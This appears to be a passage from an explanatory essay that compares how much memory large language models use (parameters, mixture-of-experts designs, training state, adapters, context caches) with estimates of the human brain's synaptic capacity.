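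The largest open model in Li's survey, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, they would take up 800 and 500 gigabytes, about 1/70 and 1/120 of the 59 terabytes of synaptic capacity. They store far more obscure facts than any person does, so a model with only one person's knowledge could presumably be smaller.

Models like these also provide evidence on Cannell's claim that saving computation takes a lot of memory. They are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested small mixtures of experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, and found that ordinary models stored 1.3 times as much factual knowledge per parameter. Storing the same facts in a mixture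 of experts therefore took only about 30% more memory, whereas Cannell's argument requires a trade-off closer to a thousandfold.

The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose parameter counts, so Li estimated them from how many questions about obscure facts the models answer correctly. The estimates have a wide margin of error. Li put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 5.3 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.7 to 17.1 trillion, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. The method fails when a model declines to answer. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, probably because the later versions refuse more often. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even 17.1 trillion parameters would hold at most 7.7 terabytes, about an eighth of the brain's synaptic capacity.

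### What a model's size leaves out

None of these results involves moving a body. A model can write proofs without storing how to hold a pen, so its size isn't evidence of how much memory physical skill requires.

Many models can also look things up, for example by searching the web, which gives them access to far more text than they store. The size of such a model understates how much information the whole system uses. People use books and search engines too, so a fair comparison would let both people and models look things up, or neither.

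Learning during use is a bigger omission, because training takes much more memory than running a finished model. A common training method stores a 2-byte copy of each parameter, a 4-byte copy precise enough to register small corrections, the latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Running the same model at 4 bits per parameter takes 500 gigabytes.

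A model could learn by training only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while its original parameters stay fixed. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on their 2.2-million-parameter model stored 2 to 3.4 bits per added parameter. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a year of waking life supplies about 42 million bits, which would fit in 12 to 21 million added parameters. Training these would take about 0.2 to 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, so the obstacle to this kind of learning is the repetition it needs, not memory. In one test on a larger model, training presented each sequence about 320 times, while people often remember something that happened once.

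Models can already use information that appeared only once, if it is still in their context, which is the text they are currently processing. This takes a lot of memory, because a model stores the results of earlier calculations for every token in the context to avoid repeating them. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, stores 516 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, stores the results in compressed form and needs 70 kilobytes per token.

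At three tokens a second for 16 hours, a person takes in about 173,000 tokens a day. Keeping a day of this in context would take 12 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3's method and 89 with Llama's. A year would take 4.4 or 33 terabytes, which is close to the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. The text alone would take about 0.7 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes over 70 years. A machine could keep just the text and search it when necessary, but it would have to process each passage again before using it.
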